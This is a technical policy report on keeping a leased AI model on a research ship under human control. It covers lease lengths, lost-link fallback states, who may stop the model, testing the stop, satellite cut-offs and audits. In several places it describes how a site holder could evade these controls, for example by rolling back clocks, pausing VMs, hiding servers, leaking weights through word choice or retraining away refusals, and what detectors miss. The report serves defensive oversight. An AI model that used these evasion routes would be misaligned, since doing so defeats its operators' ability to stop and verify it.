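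Another option is to limit the amount of work instead of the time. The chips in Petrie's design count operations. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) would count a chip's clock cycles, and suggests comparing several hardware clocks on the chip to detect tampering. The vessel's software could count tokens. Six hours at full speed is

1,000 tokens a second × 21,600 seconds = 21.6 million tokens.

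Setting the clock back wouldn't add to this token allowance. But if the scientists used the model at a tenth of full speed, the allowance would last 60 hours, so with a token limit alone, people on shore wouldn't know exactly when the model would stop. The licence should set both a time limit and a token limit, and end when the model reaches either one.

### Why a lease binds only a sealed copy

The software that holds the key enforces the lease, and a sealed model can't run without that software. With an open model, the institute can add an expiry date to its own chat service, but anyone with access to the model file can load it into a program without one. The same is true of an unsealed copy of a closed model, and of a sealed copy once somebody has extracted its weights.

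Putting the lease in the chips would close this gap, because the chips would stop whatever model they were running. Petrie proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into each chip. Every block would control an essential function and check licences independently, so a thief would have to disable most of them without damaging the chip. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up only about 0.5% of a chip like Nvidia's H100. The design is for future chips, and the vessel's H200s don't have it.

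A lock on the chips would be much worse for the site holder, because the open fallback model would stop along with the sealed one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that a chip with an expired licence could instead keep working at reduced capacity. Governments are the main intended users of these designs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes chip licences as a "pause button" that would let governments halt large AI projects after the hardware is in use.

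Renewing a chip lock would also be harder over an emergency channel. If each of the ship's 16 GPUs had 10,000 blocks and each block needed its own 64-byte signature, one renewal would be about 10 MB. The ship's normal downlink could receive that in under half a second, but a 9.6 kbit/s radio would need more than two hours.

### How long the lease should last

A longer lease causes fewer false stops, meaning stops that nobody ordered. It also gives a misused model longer to run after the shore has decided to stop it. On the same exponential assumption as for the location checks, the chance that an outage lasts longer than *L* is e^(−L/m), where *m* is the mean length. With *f* outages a year, each starting with a full lease of length *L*,

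false stops a year ≈ f × e^(−L/m).

The vessel has 50 outages a year, averaging two hours. A six-hour lease therefore gives 50 × e⁻³, or about 2.5 false stops a year. A 24-hour lease gives 50 × e⁻¹², or about one every 3,000 years.

| Length of lease | False stops a year | Longest wait for a decision to stop to take effect | Model time lost in a three-day outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 18 | 2 hours | 70 hours |
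| 6 hours | 2.5 | 6 hours | 66 hours |
| 12 hours | 0.12 | 12 hours | 60 hours |
| 24 hours | Almost none | 24 hours | 48 hours |
| 96 hours | Almost none | 96 hours | None |

The third column applies when a stop command can't get through.

The calculation is sensitive to how often the ship renews. Hourly renewal is nearly as good as a full lease and raises the figure for a six-hour lease only from 2.5 to about 3.2. If the software waits until the lease is about to run out, an outage can start with anything from zero to six hours left. The average then becomes

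f × (m ÷ L) × (1 − e^(−L/m)),

which is about 16 false stops a year for a six-hour lease and four for a 24-hour one.

Real outage lengths don't follow an exponential distribution, and this matters more. The formula predicts an outage of three days or more once in tens of trillions of years, yet a storm could easily disable the antenna for that long. Suppose one outage in a year lasts 72 hours and the other 49 average 34 minutes. The mean is still two hours, so the formula predicts the same number of false stops as before. But the long outage would cause one false stop under either a 6-hour or a 24-hour lease, and the short outages would almost never cause any. Extending the lease from 6 to 24 hours would save only 18 of the 66 lost hours. The operator should therefore check the longest outages in the ship's records before relying on an average.

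Published uptime figures don't help much in planning for a lost link. Futurism quotes Starlink's claim of more than 99.9% average uptime, which would allow just under nine hours of outages a year. But an average over all customers doesn't describe one ship with a damaged antenna, or show whether the nine hours come all at once. Marine Link (2026) carried a Reuters report that a Starlink outage in August 2025 left two dozen of the US Navy's uncrewed boats adrift off California for almost an hour. The outage was global, so a second Starlink terminal on each boat wouldn't have helped.

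A second, independent route for renewals would help more than a longer lease. The Australian Department of Defence's *Australian Naval Classification Rules* (2024) call for large uncrewed vessels to be able to send distress alerts to shore by at least two independent means, each using a different radio service. A licence is small enough to send by satellite phone on another company's network. Petrie suggests physically transporting storage devices in an emergency, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* allows for people to handle the check-ins. A captain could even read the numbers over the phone, since a 128-bit random number is 32 characters in hexadecimal and a 64-byte signature is 128 characters.

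The second route has to carry the checks as well as the permission, but the vessel's location checks depend on its main satellite terminal and fail when that terminal is broken. The developer and site holder would therefore have to agree beforehand on a reduced set of checks, such as a new attestation report, the satellite phone's position and photographs of the seals.

The vessel probably doesn't need a second route, because it has the open model. With a six-hour lease, it would lose about five hours of the sealed model a year to ordinary outages, since an outage that has already lasted six hours lasts another two on average, assuming outage lengths are exponentially distributed. That is a small loss for cutting the longest wait from 24 hours to six. If the antenna breaks for three days, the sealed model stays off until the crew repair it.

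An adversary jamming a military container's link can choose how long the outage lasts. A ship at 15 knots covers 167 km in six hours and may leave the range of a jammer on land. A fixed container can't move out of range, so its commander would have a good reason to ask for a lease of several days.

### What the system should do when contact fails

*Lost-link behaviour* is what a system does when it loses contact with its controllers. Here, *read-only service* means the model can still answer questions and search files, but can't use tools to change anything.

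| Behaviour | Where it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | Work that can wait, such as sorting stored images | Something physical may depend on the model's next answer |
| Drop to a weaker model | Sites that have tested a fallback on their own work | The weaker model may misunderstand a half-finished task |
| Read-only service | Advice, diagnosis and searching manuals | People may act on bad advice with nobody ashore watching |
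| Carry on | Short outages, and work that is dangerous to interrupt | Misuse or a fault continues until the link returns or the lease ends |

A site can switch behaviours as an outage goes on. On the vessel, the sealed model can carry on for up to six hours, then the open model takes over. The handover should happen between batches of images, so that the open model doesn't have to finish a batch the sealed model started. The scientists' sign-in rights lapse after 72 hours without contact, which ends ordinary use of the open model too.

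Halting the model can hurt people when a machine depends on it. Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) discusses automated vehicles that stop in a live traffic lane after a fault, and argues that even if occasional failures of this kind are inevitable and perhaps acceptable, they are still failures. A model that directs haul trucks at a mine could cause the same problem by stopping with two trucks at a blind junction. Handing control to a person may be the safest response to some changes but unsafe after others, according to University of York's *Defining safe system response to changes*. An operator who has been doing something else may need several minutes to understand what is happening.

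When halting the model would be dangerous, the site needs a simpler system that can bring the machinery to a safe condition without it. Removing the lease isn't enough, because a broken fan or a software crash can stop the model just as suddenly. NASA similarly requires that crewed spacecraft be able to make themselves safe if communication fails or the crew can't act, and that the functions that keep the crew alive not depend on contact with Earth. By the same logic, no function that keeps people alive on a ship or drilling rig should depend on a leased model.

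A lease adds a danger that ordinary faults don't, because an enemy can time the jamming of the link so that the lease expires at a bad moment. Ending the lease in two stages helps. At a mine, the model could stop accepting new jobs an hour before expiry and use that hour to finish the current ones and park the trucks. The software would then wipe the weights when the lease expires.

The most detailed rules for ships are in the International Maritime Organization's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, adopted in 2026. When an autonomous ship can no longer operate within its planned limits, the code calls for it to enter a *fallback state* that its designers defined in advance. The designers should assess the risks of each fallback state and make it possible to test how the ship enters and leaves it. The ship should also notify its crew and remote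 operators when it enters one. A ship may need more than one fallback state, since anchoring works in shallow water but not in the deep ocean.

The code's fallback states are a good template for lost-link behaviour, especially on an uncrewed platform like Panthalassa's, but the code doesn't bind the research vessel. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), it took effect on 1 July 2026 as a voluntary code for cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, and a mandatory version isn't expected to be in force until 2032. It also covers the ship's own functions, not a model that sorts plankton.

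### What drones and nuclear locks can teach

Drone designers have dealt with lost links for decades. A typical drone that loses contact waits briefly for the signal to return, then flies home along a set route or lands. The pilot chooses this behaviour before take-off, so other people can predict where the drone will go. In the United States, large drones can broadcast a transponder code to alert air traffic controllers that the link is down. A remote AI system should likewise show everyone on site that it is out of contact, and staff on shore should have a written copy of what it will do next.

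The proposed US rule for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight, known as Part 108, would make operators report unplanned landings and loss of control, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*. The Federal Aviation Administration sent the final rule for White House review on 10 July 2026 (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The reporting duty is worth copying for AI models, because a developer that learns of every false stop across its customers can see which lease lengths are too short.

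The comparison with drones fails in two ways. A drone has to do something when the link fails, because it is in the air and its battery is running down, whereas a model that only sorts images can stop without hurting anyone. A drone's owner also normally wants it back, but the designer of a lease has to allow for a site holder who cut the link on purpose.

Locks on nuclear weapons are closer to a lease in that respect. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called *permissive action links*, installed on US nuclear weapons in Europe. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) lists whom the locks are meant to stop: enemy countries, terrorists, US troops who have gone rogue or are under pressure, and US allies. Allies were the original reason for the locks, because the US was keeping its weapons on their territory, much as a developer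 leaves a sealed model with a site holder it only partly trusts.

The locks drew the same objection as leases. US military leaders doubted that one device could improve both safety and readiness, and the original name, "prohibited action link", was replaced with a friendlier one. War on the Rocks describes the locks as codes that someone must enter before a warhead arms, which are meant to keep weapons safe in transit and storage. It argues that no command system can reconcile the flexibility needed in war with tight control over nuclear weapons. A commander who needs a lease renewed mid-battle has a milder version of this problem.

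The mechanism is different, however, because a nuclear weapon stays locked for almost its whole life and a code unlocks it for a single use. A false refusal matters only in the rare moment when somebody has authorised that use. A model works all day, so it needs permission thousands of times, and a false refusal interrupts ordinary work. A thief who gets past a model's lock can also make any number of copies, which is not possible with a stolen bomb. The engineering is hard to borrow too because, according to a page at Columbia University, little is public about how the locks work.

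Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, points out that a well-known story about American missiles confuses permissive action links with a different kind of control. In the story, soldiers defeated a control they disliked by setting the launch code to 00000000. It is still sensible to check that nobody has set a ship's emergency code to something as easy to guess.

### Who may order a stop and who may override it

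Stopping the model by mistake would lose the vessel a few hours of research, but stopping it late could let serious misuse continue. One person should therefore be able to stop the model, while restarting it should require more than one.

| Who | What they can stop | How | Who must agree to a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain | Any model on board | Stop button, or the breaker for the computer rack | Captain and duty manager |
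| Chief scientist | Any model on board | Stop button | Captain and duty manager |
| Duty manager ashore | Any model on board | Stop command, or a call to the captain | Captain and duty manager |
| Developer | The sealed copy only | Stop command, or refusing renewal | Developer, captain and duty manager |

Switching off the breaker is the most reliable method because it works even if the software has failed or somebody has tampered with it. The rack should be on its own circuit, so that the captain can cut its power without affecting navigation or the radio. The table doesn't include governments because they would normally act through the developer or the institute, as the US Commerce Department did with Fable 5.

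The captain needs authority over everyone else aboard, as on conventional ships. The MASS Code calls for a human master who is responsible for the ship in every mode of operation, has the means to intervene, and retains overriding authority. The Nautical Institute's *Maritime Safety at the IMO* adds that if there are people on board, the master should be there too. If a scientist objects that a stop will ruin an experiment, the captain can listen after the model has stopped.

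It is harder to say whether the captain may keep a model running against the developer's wishes. Before departure, the developer could supply a sealed emergency licence that extends the lease once, by 24 hours, on one named machine. The software would record its use and refuse it a second time, which requires a counter that survives a restart and that the site holder can't reset. The licence would raise the longest wait for a model on a six-hour lease to stop to 30 hours, so the developer has to count the extra 24 hours as part of the term. An emergency licence makes sense for a naval unit that depends on the model. The vessel doesn't need one, because nobody's safety depends on the sealed model and the open one is already on board.

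The contract should separate the technical lease from the commercial agreement. Otherwise, a six-hour lease would let the developer threaten to shut off the model at six hours' notice in an argument about money, which is the kind of power that worried the Pentagon. The developer can promise to renew the lease automatically every hour unless it has evidence of theft or serious misuse, discovers a dangerous flaw or receives a legal order. It could end the arrangement for any other reason only at an agreed port call. The developer could still break this promise, but the institute would then have a clear claim for damages.

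Both sides also have to prepare for a criminal who breaks into the shore systems. The MASS Code calls for a separate way to isolate a compromised control centre. The ship must then enter a fallback state and reconnect only once somebody has confirmed the centre is secure. The vessel's captain could tell the gateway to ignore the key service. The sealed model would then stop within six hours, which is an acceptable fallback. To confirm a suspicious command, the captain should ring a number from a printed list, not one in the message.

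Petrie considers what happens if someone steals or destroys the signing keys. A thief could issue licences indefinitely, so using the keys should require several parties to cooperate. If every copy of the keys were destroyed, no one could renew the leases, so the developer needs backups in different places. The developer also needs a second key service, because if one server supports 20 ships and fails for more than six hours, all 20 sealed models will stop even though every satellite link is working.

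### Testing the stop

A stop that has only ever worked in a demonstration may fail when someone needs it. Before the ship leaves Southampton, the institute and the developer should test it together, including the ways a dishonest site holder might try to prevent it:

| Test | Result to expect |
|---|---|
| Send a stop command with the link up | Last token within a minute; signed receipt ashore |
| Send the same command again after a restart | The ship ignores it |
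| Disconnect the antenna for seven hours | The sealed model stops at six hours or slightly earlier; the open model takes over |
| Set the server's clock back by three hours | No extra time on the lease |
| Pause the virtual machine past the end of the lease, then resume it | No answers until a new licence arrives |
| Restart the server with the antenna disconnected | The sealed model stays off |
| Press the stop button while the model is halfway through a batch | No damaged files; a clear record of which images remain |

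The technician can help, but someone else should run the tests and examine the results. An engineer from the developer should also check that the software has wiped the memory, since a model that refuses requests looks the same from the outside whether or not the memory has been wiped.

A few successful drills are weak evidence that a stop works. A stop that failed half the time would still pass four quarterly drills in a row about 6% of the time. Automatic tests can provide evidence faster. Every night, the key service could stop the sealed model by command and then restart it, which would take a little over three minutes for reloading. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be only about 5%. Once a week, the service could let the lease run out instead. These tests use uncompromised software on a working link, so they measure reliability, not resistance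 to an attacker.

People need practice too. Twice a voyage, the duty manager could phone the captain at an inconvenient hour and ask for the model to be stopped at the breaker, timed from the start of the call to the loss of power. In one of these drills, the caller should not know the agreed password. The captain should refuse the order and ring the number on the printed list, which the captain should be able to find in the dark.

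## What the satellite operator can see and cut off

If the captain doesn't answer the phone, people ashore could ask the satellite company to cut the ship's link, which it can do without help from anyone on board. But the company knows very little about what the antenna is connected to, and cutting the link doesn't stop a model on the ship from serving users there.

### What the network knows about a terminal

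A satellite network has to recognise a terminal before carrying its traffic. When Ukraine began registering Starlink terminals in 2026, its Ministry of Defence asked owners for the kit number on the box, the terminal's identifier and the account number, which is linked to a name and a payment card (*Countering russian drones*).

Starlink's *South Korea Privacy Notice* (2025) lists what the company collects about a connection, including the amount of data delivered over time, delays, the antenna's orientation and location, and details of devices on the Wi-Fi network. It also lists "location data (not precise geolocation)", so it is unclear how exact the recorded position is. It is probably exact enough for the vessel's key service, which only has to check that the terminal is within 50 km of the ship's reported position.

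Registration shows who opened the account, which may not be who uses the terminal. Kolomychenko (2026), in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia’s Military?*, describes Russian troops using terminals brought in through third countries and registered to front men.

Encryption hides a message's contents, but not its size, timing or destination server. Viasat, a rival operator, says it records the website domains that customers visit and the general location of the ship or aircraft. The institute can hide most destinations by sending everything through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel to its own server in Southampton. Using its own router instead of the satellite company's should also keep the list of devices on board private.

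The satellite company can share these records with others. Starlink's policy allows disclosure to regulators and police to protect people from death or serious injury (Duong, 2025, *Starlink globalizes its policies and adds specificities for Nigeria and South Korea*). In January 2026, Starlink changed the policy again so that it could use personal information to train AI models. Customers have to opt out if they don't want unnamed "third-party collaborators" to train on their data too (Duong, 2026, *Starlink allows third-party collaborators to use personal information globally*).

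### Whether traffic could reveal a model

Encrypted traffic to a hosted model can still reveal which model is in use and what kind of question the user asked. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten small open models and kept only the size, timing and direction of each packet. Their classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. It assigned the prompt to the correct one of six categories 76.7% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. The method works because each model streams its replies with its own timing pattern, and different kinds of question produce replies of different lengths. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes similar classifiers that detect conversations on one sensitive topic, with nearly perfect scores for many models.

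A satellite operator would find this harder. The classifier in the first study had a complete list of the possible models, and the researchers assumed that an eavesdropper could tell where each exchange began and ended. On the vessel, the crew's email and video calls would share the tunnel with the model's traffic. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) reports that major providers already send tokens in batches and pad their messages to disguise their sizes, although it treats these as basic defences.

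Those experiments involved people using a model over a network, so we can only infer whether an operator could tell that a remote site is *running* one. If all the users are on board, their requests and replies never cross the link, and the operator can't see them. If the users are ashore, as Panthalassa plans for its floating platforms, short requests go to the terminal and longer replies stream back from it, which is the reverse of ordinary browsing. An operator could look for that pattern, but it would be easy to hide because the vessel's model produces only 32 kilobits a second at full speed, and the site could send its replies in batches.

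The satellite operator may learn more from a model's safety controls than from the model itself. A ship that contacts a developer's key service every hour is almost certainly carrying a sealed copy of the developer's model. A VPN would hide the service's address but not the hourly pattern of traffic, which a navy might want to disguise by sending dummy messages.

The operator's records of data volume could also help investigate a theft. The 2.3-day upload needed to steal the ship's model weights would stand out if the ship normally sends only text, but not if it sends hundreds of gigabytes of images every day. An ordinary traffic record is therefore very weak evidence that a site has no model, or that nobody has stolen one.

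### Coverage limits and approved terminals in Ukraine

Starlink's record in Ukraine shows that the effect of a shut-off can depend on who decides to use it. In late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, and the service's intended users lost access. GCN's *Musk cuts Starlink access during Ukraine counteroffensive* cites three people who told Reuters about the order and said that staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. According to Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine’s Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025), surveillance drones went dark and artillery units that used Starlink for aiming struggled.

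Musk has also said he refused a Ukrainian request to activate Starlink as far as Sevastopol, where the Russian fleet was anchored. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in "a major act of war". He was apparently consulting Ukrainian and US officials at the time, but he made the decision himself.

After Russian forces began putting Starlink terminals on attack drones, Ukraine's cabinet adopted a resolution allowing only registered terminals to work in the country. The defence ministry compiles the list, and SpaceX blocks all other terminals. SpaceX also shuts down terminals that travel faster than 90 km/h. The vessel would stay under such a limit because its top speed is 28 km/h, but a container on a truck or under a helicopter could exceed it.

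This worked within about a week. Ukrainian News reports that the cooperation was first mentioned publicly on 29 January 2026, and IntelliNews reports that Russian troops complained of mass disruption on 5 February. An adviser to Ukraine's defence minister said that Russian units had "lost all control". Later that month, Kolomychenko expected inconvenience and slower coordination but no collapse, because the troops still had radios and fibre-optic cables. Her assessment seems more reliable, since the adviser had an interest in the measure's success.

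The list also cut off Ukrainian units that hadn't registered in time. In *How to complete Starlink verification*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence told owners to allow up to 48 hours after applying. Owners couldn't check whether a terminal was on the list, and the ministry wouldn't yet explain how to appeal, calling it a security matter. Russian forces tried to recruit Ukrainians to register terminals for them, and an investigator thought they might be able to alter serial numbers.

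### Scam compounds and smuggled terminals

Blocking every terminal that isn't on a list is fast but cuts off many innocent users. In Myanmar, SpaceX instead had to identify which terminals to block. Criminal groups there run compounds where workers defraud people online. After Thailand cut its cross-border internet connections to some of these areas in February 2025, the compounds relied more on Starlink, which isn't licensed in Myanmar. The Stimson Center's *Lifeline or Liability* cites a count by the International Justice Mission, a charity, of 2,492 Starlink connections at eight major compounds in April 2025, more than double the number a year earlier.

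In October, SpaceX announced that it had disabled more than 2,500 Starlink kits "in the vicinity of suspected 'scam centers'". The Record's *SpaceX disables more than 2,000 Starlink devices used in Myanmar scam compounds* notes that it was unclear when the company had done this. If it acted shortly before the announcement, it did so about eight months after investigators reported widespread Starlink use in the compounds. A US senator had also written to the company in July. Some reports said SpaceX had still missed terminals in two compounds. In November, the US Justice Department obtained seizure warrants for terminals and indicated that SpaceX should disable them.

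The number of people cut off by mistake is unknown. Shutting down terminals by location could easily cut off a clinic next to a scam compound, and Stimson reports that 80 of Myanmar's 330 cities have no traditional internet access. Stimson also expects scammers to respond by moving or smuggling in new terminals.

There is a growing black market for Starlink in countries that haven't licensed it, and many of its customers have good reasons for wanting a connection. A government can ban the terminals, but officials have to find them themselves unless Starlink blocks service in the area. Internet in Space's *Satellite Internet Regulations by Country*, an unsigned web page, reports that Chinese maritime officers did this in late 2025 and penalised a foreign ship for using Starlink in Chinese waters. The report may not be reliable, but it fits the company's own guidance. Starlink's *What are the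 limitations of Global Priority service plans?* tells ships to use the service in territorial waters only where SpaceX or the customer holds a licence, which suggests that a connection can work where using it is illegal.

### What cutting the link does to a model

Cutting the satellite link makes a drone that needs a live connection much less useful, but an AI model may still work well without one. The effect of a cut therefore depends on where the model runs and who uses it.

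| Model and users | What happens to use | What people ashore lose |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, used from the ship | Stops at once | Nothing, because the model and its logs are ashore |
| Model on a floating platform, used only from shore | Stops, apart from jobs already in the queue | Any sight of the machine and the means to send it commands |
| Sealed copy, used on board | Continues until the lease expires, at most six hours | Logs, location checks and stop commands |
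| Open model, used on board | Can continue indefinitely | Logs and stop commands, with no lease to limit the gap |

Cutting the link is very effective against harm that has to travel over it. If an agent on board is attacking outside computers, the cut stops the attack. If a thief is uploading the weights, a cut after 12 hours leaves the thief with at most 216 GB of a 1 TB file, which isn't a working model. In both cases somebody aboard could continue by other means, but the cut at least gains time.

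Cutting the satellite link is a poor response to misuse by people on the ship. If a scientist were using the open model for something dangerous, cutting the link would stop the logs that revealed the misuse and block the stop command, while the scientist carried on. The duty manager should first send the stop command, wait for the signed receipt and try the captain by satellite phone. Only then should the manager ask the satellite company to cut the link, and only if the danger depends on it.

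A restricted service would often be better than a complete cut. The satellite company could limit the terminal to 128 kilobits a second. The log of the model's replies would use at most a quarter of that capacity, but uploading 1 TB would take about two years. Starlink already slows down customers who exceed their data allowance, so limiting the speed is possible, though the company may not offer it for this purpose. If the institute's equipment doesn't hide the destinations, the satellite company could also restrict the terminal to the addresses of the key service and log server.

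Cutting off a terminal by mistake can do more damage than the satellite company realises. If the vessel were dropped from a list of approved terminals and waited 48 hours to be restored, its sealed model would be unavailable for at least 42 of those hours. After 12 hours, staff on shore would also start treating the silence as a possible theft.

Some governments may want to deny satellite service to any site running an unapproved model. Since traffic doesn't reliably show which sites those are, they would have to require approval for every terminal in the area, as Ukraine did. That may be justified in a war, but it would place a very heavy burden on other users and still leave local models running.

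### Rival networks and network-wide outages

If one satellite company cuts off a site, the cut lasts only until the site connects through another. Stimson lists Eutelsat OneWeb and Inmarsat as already operating in Asia, and Amazon Leo and several Chinese networks as prospective competitors. Ships have used Starlink's rivals for years. OneWeb's first commercial installation at sea was on a German research vessel, the *Polarstern*, in 2023, according to Analysys Mason's *More wins for Starlink maritime*. Stimson wants satellite companies to agree on common safeguards so that criminals can't get around them by switching supplier, but no industry body enforces any.

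A second network protects an honest site against failures like the one on 24 July 2025, when Starlink's service went down around the world at about 19:13 UTC and took roughly two and a half hours to recover. Traffic fell to 16% of its normal level, according to measurements cited in Malik's *Starlink suffers rare global outage as software failure disrupts services worldwide*.

*Starlink Outage Analysis* (2025), by the monitoring company ThousandEyes, infers the cause of the outage from how it spread. Each satellite circles the Earth in 91 to 95 minutes, so broken satellites would have caused a failure that moved from region to region. Instead, every region lost service at once, which suggested a fault in the central software that assigns terminals to satellites and routes their traffic. Starlink's head of engineering confirmed that internal software had failed, and an industry report blamed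 an upgrade to computers on the ground.

The vessel's six-hour lease would have survived that outage, while a two-hour lease would have expired. A developer with 20 ships on Starlink would have lost contact with all of them in the same minute, which almost certainly means a network fault. Losing contact with only one ship would need a closer look.

ThousandEyes recommends combining satellite with connections that don't depend on the same control software. On the open ocean, that means another company's satellites.

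### One company with a switch over other people's systems

The objection to using satellite companies to control AI is that it gives a few private firms even more power. Musk's order in 2022 affected an army's operations, and the soldiers had no say in it and no way to appeal. The Space Review's *Golden domes, fragile firms*, an opinion piece, argues that the problem extends beyond deliberate shut-offs. When capacity is short, software selects within milliseconds whose traffic gets through, so a setting that someone chose for commercial reasons can look like a political decision in a crisis.

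SpaceX may also have a conflict of interest. Musk founded the AI developer xAI, so the company providing the vessel's satellite link may have an interest in a competitor of the model's developer. None of the shut-offs above targeted a rival AI company, but a developer would be right to worry about depending on a rival for its monitoring.

The case for letting satellite companies cut service is strong, because without that power Ukraine could not have disconnected the terminals on Russian drones, and scam compounds could keep theirs. It matters more who decides. In Ukraine in 2026, a public authority made the decision and published instructions for getting a terminal approved. This was clearly better than a private order to an engineer, but people cut off by mistake had no published way to appeal.

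The satellite company is badly placed to decide by itself whether to cut off a site because of AI. It can't see whether the site is running a model, let alone whether the model is dangerous, and cutting the link may leave a model running with nobody monitoring it remotely. The company should cut the link only on a lawful order or at the site holder's request, except in an emergency such as an attack on its own network.

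### What to put in the service contract

A standard contract gives the customer very little protection. A 2025 version of Starlink's US terms of service lets the company suspend service immediately and without notice for reasons including a government agency's request or a security problem. The terms limit the company's liability to what the customer paid over the previous six months, and describe the service as unsuitable for "mission-critical or safety-of-life" use. The British institute would sign a different version, but should look for similar clauses.

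Starlink's *Priority Plan Service Level Agreement* guarantees that the network will be available 99.9% of the time in each billing month, which allows about 45 minutes of outages in a 31-day month. The vessel averages more than eight hours of outages a month, but many of them wouldn't qualify for compensation. The agreement excludes outages caused by radio interference, obstructions, an unstable power supply and, for one type of antenna, a tilt of more than 20 degrees, which a ship can reach in heavy seas. When an outage does qualify, the customer gets 20% off that month's bill, whether the link was down for an hour or a week.

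The institute should try to negotiate these additions:

| What to agree | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Terminal identifiers, planned route and permission for use at sea | Makes an automatic block less likely when the ship changes region |
| A call to the duty manager before a suspension, or as soon as the law allows | Lets the shore distinguish a suspension from a storm or a theft |
| A restricted service for 72 hours before a complete cut, where lawful | Keeps logs, lease renewals and stop commands working |
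| A named contact and a 24-hour limit for correcting mistakes | Gives the ship an appeal route |
| Position reports that the developer may see | Supports the location check before each key release |
| No AI training on the ship's data, and notice of disclosures where lawful | Protects the crew's privacy and the developer's business |

A navy may get all of this, but an institute with one ship probably won't. The institute could get better terms through a reseller that buys for hundreds of vessels. If the satellite company refuses to promise a restricted service, the institute should spend the money on a second network, because it can't renew a lease with a 20% credit. The developer should have the identifiers of both terminals, because a dishonest site holder could use the second terminal to stay online after the first company cuts off service.

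## Inspecting a remote site and dealing with a missing one

A site holder could run an unregistered server or a retrained model and leave it out of the records it sends ashore, so an outsider has to compare those records with what is at the site. For the vessel, a sensible schedule is a full audit in Southampton before and after each voyage, a shorter remote audit every month, and an occasional unannounced visit at a port call.

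### The audit in order

The auditor should count the hardware first, because every later check covers only machines the auditor knows about. Staff ashore can send the 16 registered GPUs a challenge to sign, which shows that none is missing but can't reveal unregistered ones. To find those, the auditor needs the suppliers' sales records and a walk around the ship. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, would similarly have national authorities compare declared clusters with chip sales. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking data centres for hidden rooms by comparing them with their designs, as nuclear inspectors do with plants. The auditor can check the ship against its drawings in the same way. The auditor can also follow the power cables, since eight GPUs at full load use as much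 electricity as two or three kettles.

The auditor checks the software and weights next. Attestation covers the sealed copy from shore. The open model's server is harder to trust, because altered software could report the approved fingerprint while running something else. In port, the auditor should start the server from their own drive and recompute the fingerprint.

The auditor then picks some past requests and runs them again on a trusted server. A model chooses its tokens partly at random, so the log must include the *seed* used to generate the random numbers. With the same seed and weights, the second server should give almost the same reply. Rounding differences between machines change a few tokens harmlessly, and a patient attacker can hide among these changes. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr therefore combine evidence from many replies in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight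 exfiltration* (2026). Their method limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, as long as normal traffic keeps behaving as it did during calibration.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) considers a server that leaks its weights by hiding bits of them in its choice of words. It reports that replay can slow such a theft at least 200-fold for one open model. This risk is small on the vessel, since its text output is far too slow to carry 1 TB. Replay is more useful there for showing that the approved model wrote the replies. If the technician had trained away the open model's refusals, the replayed replies would probably differ from the originals. Replaying 300 replies of 500 tokens each takes two and a half minutes at the vessel's speed, plus the time to send the images.

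A separate meter on the rack can reveal work missing from the logs. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200, the same type of chip as the vessel's. A detector fitted to readings taken while the chip idled or answered requests flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in five ways, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

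The detector depends on a recording of normal work, free of any training, to set its alarm threshold. When about 5% of that recording was training, the detector completely missed one form of hidden training and gave no sign of a fault. Testing it with ordinary training didn't expose the problem either. The auditor should therefore supervise the recording in Southampton. The experiment also used a very small model on one chip, so the institute would need to run a trial on its own rack.

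If a second copy of the model answered unlogged requests, this detector would classify that as normal work. The auditor also has to estimate how much computing took place, and power draw is a poor guide. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured Nvidia A100 chips. They calculated that, in the worst case, a power record can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. Even a schedule designed to draw the same energy as honest work could hide at least 41%. If the auditor can rerun the declared work under known conditions and impose further restrictions, the limit falls to 5.9%, or about one of the vessel's 16 GPUs.

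Network records are easier to compare. If the satellite company counts much more data than the gateway does, something on the ship is bypassing the gateway.

The auditor should check each seal's number against the Southampton photographs, then open one or two servers at random. A broken seal shows that somebody went in, but an intact one is weaker evidence that nobody did, because a skilled attacker may be able to replace it. The cheap attacks on protected processors use a small extra circuit board next to the memory, and an auditor who knows the server can recognise that board.

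Interviews come last, when the auditor has discrepancies to ask about. The auditor should ask the technician, captain and chief scientist separately who opened the rack and when, and can then compare their answers with the door sensor's records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates human sources such as interviews and whistleblowers as highly feasible within a year. The crew need a way to report problems ashore without going through the captain.

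| Step | What works remotely | What needs a visit | What replaces the visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Challenges to registered chips | Looking for extra ones | Count before departure or launch |
| Software and weights | Attestation | Independent fingerprint of the open model | Attestation alone |
| Replay | All of it, if the content can leave | Replay of secret content | Nothing needed |
| Power and network | Comparing the readings | Fitting and testing the meter | Auditor's own meter, fitted beforehand |
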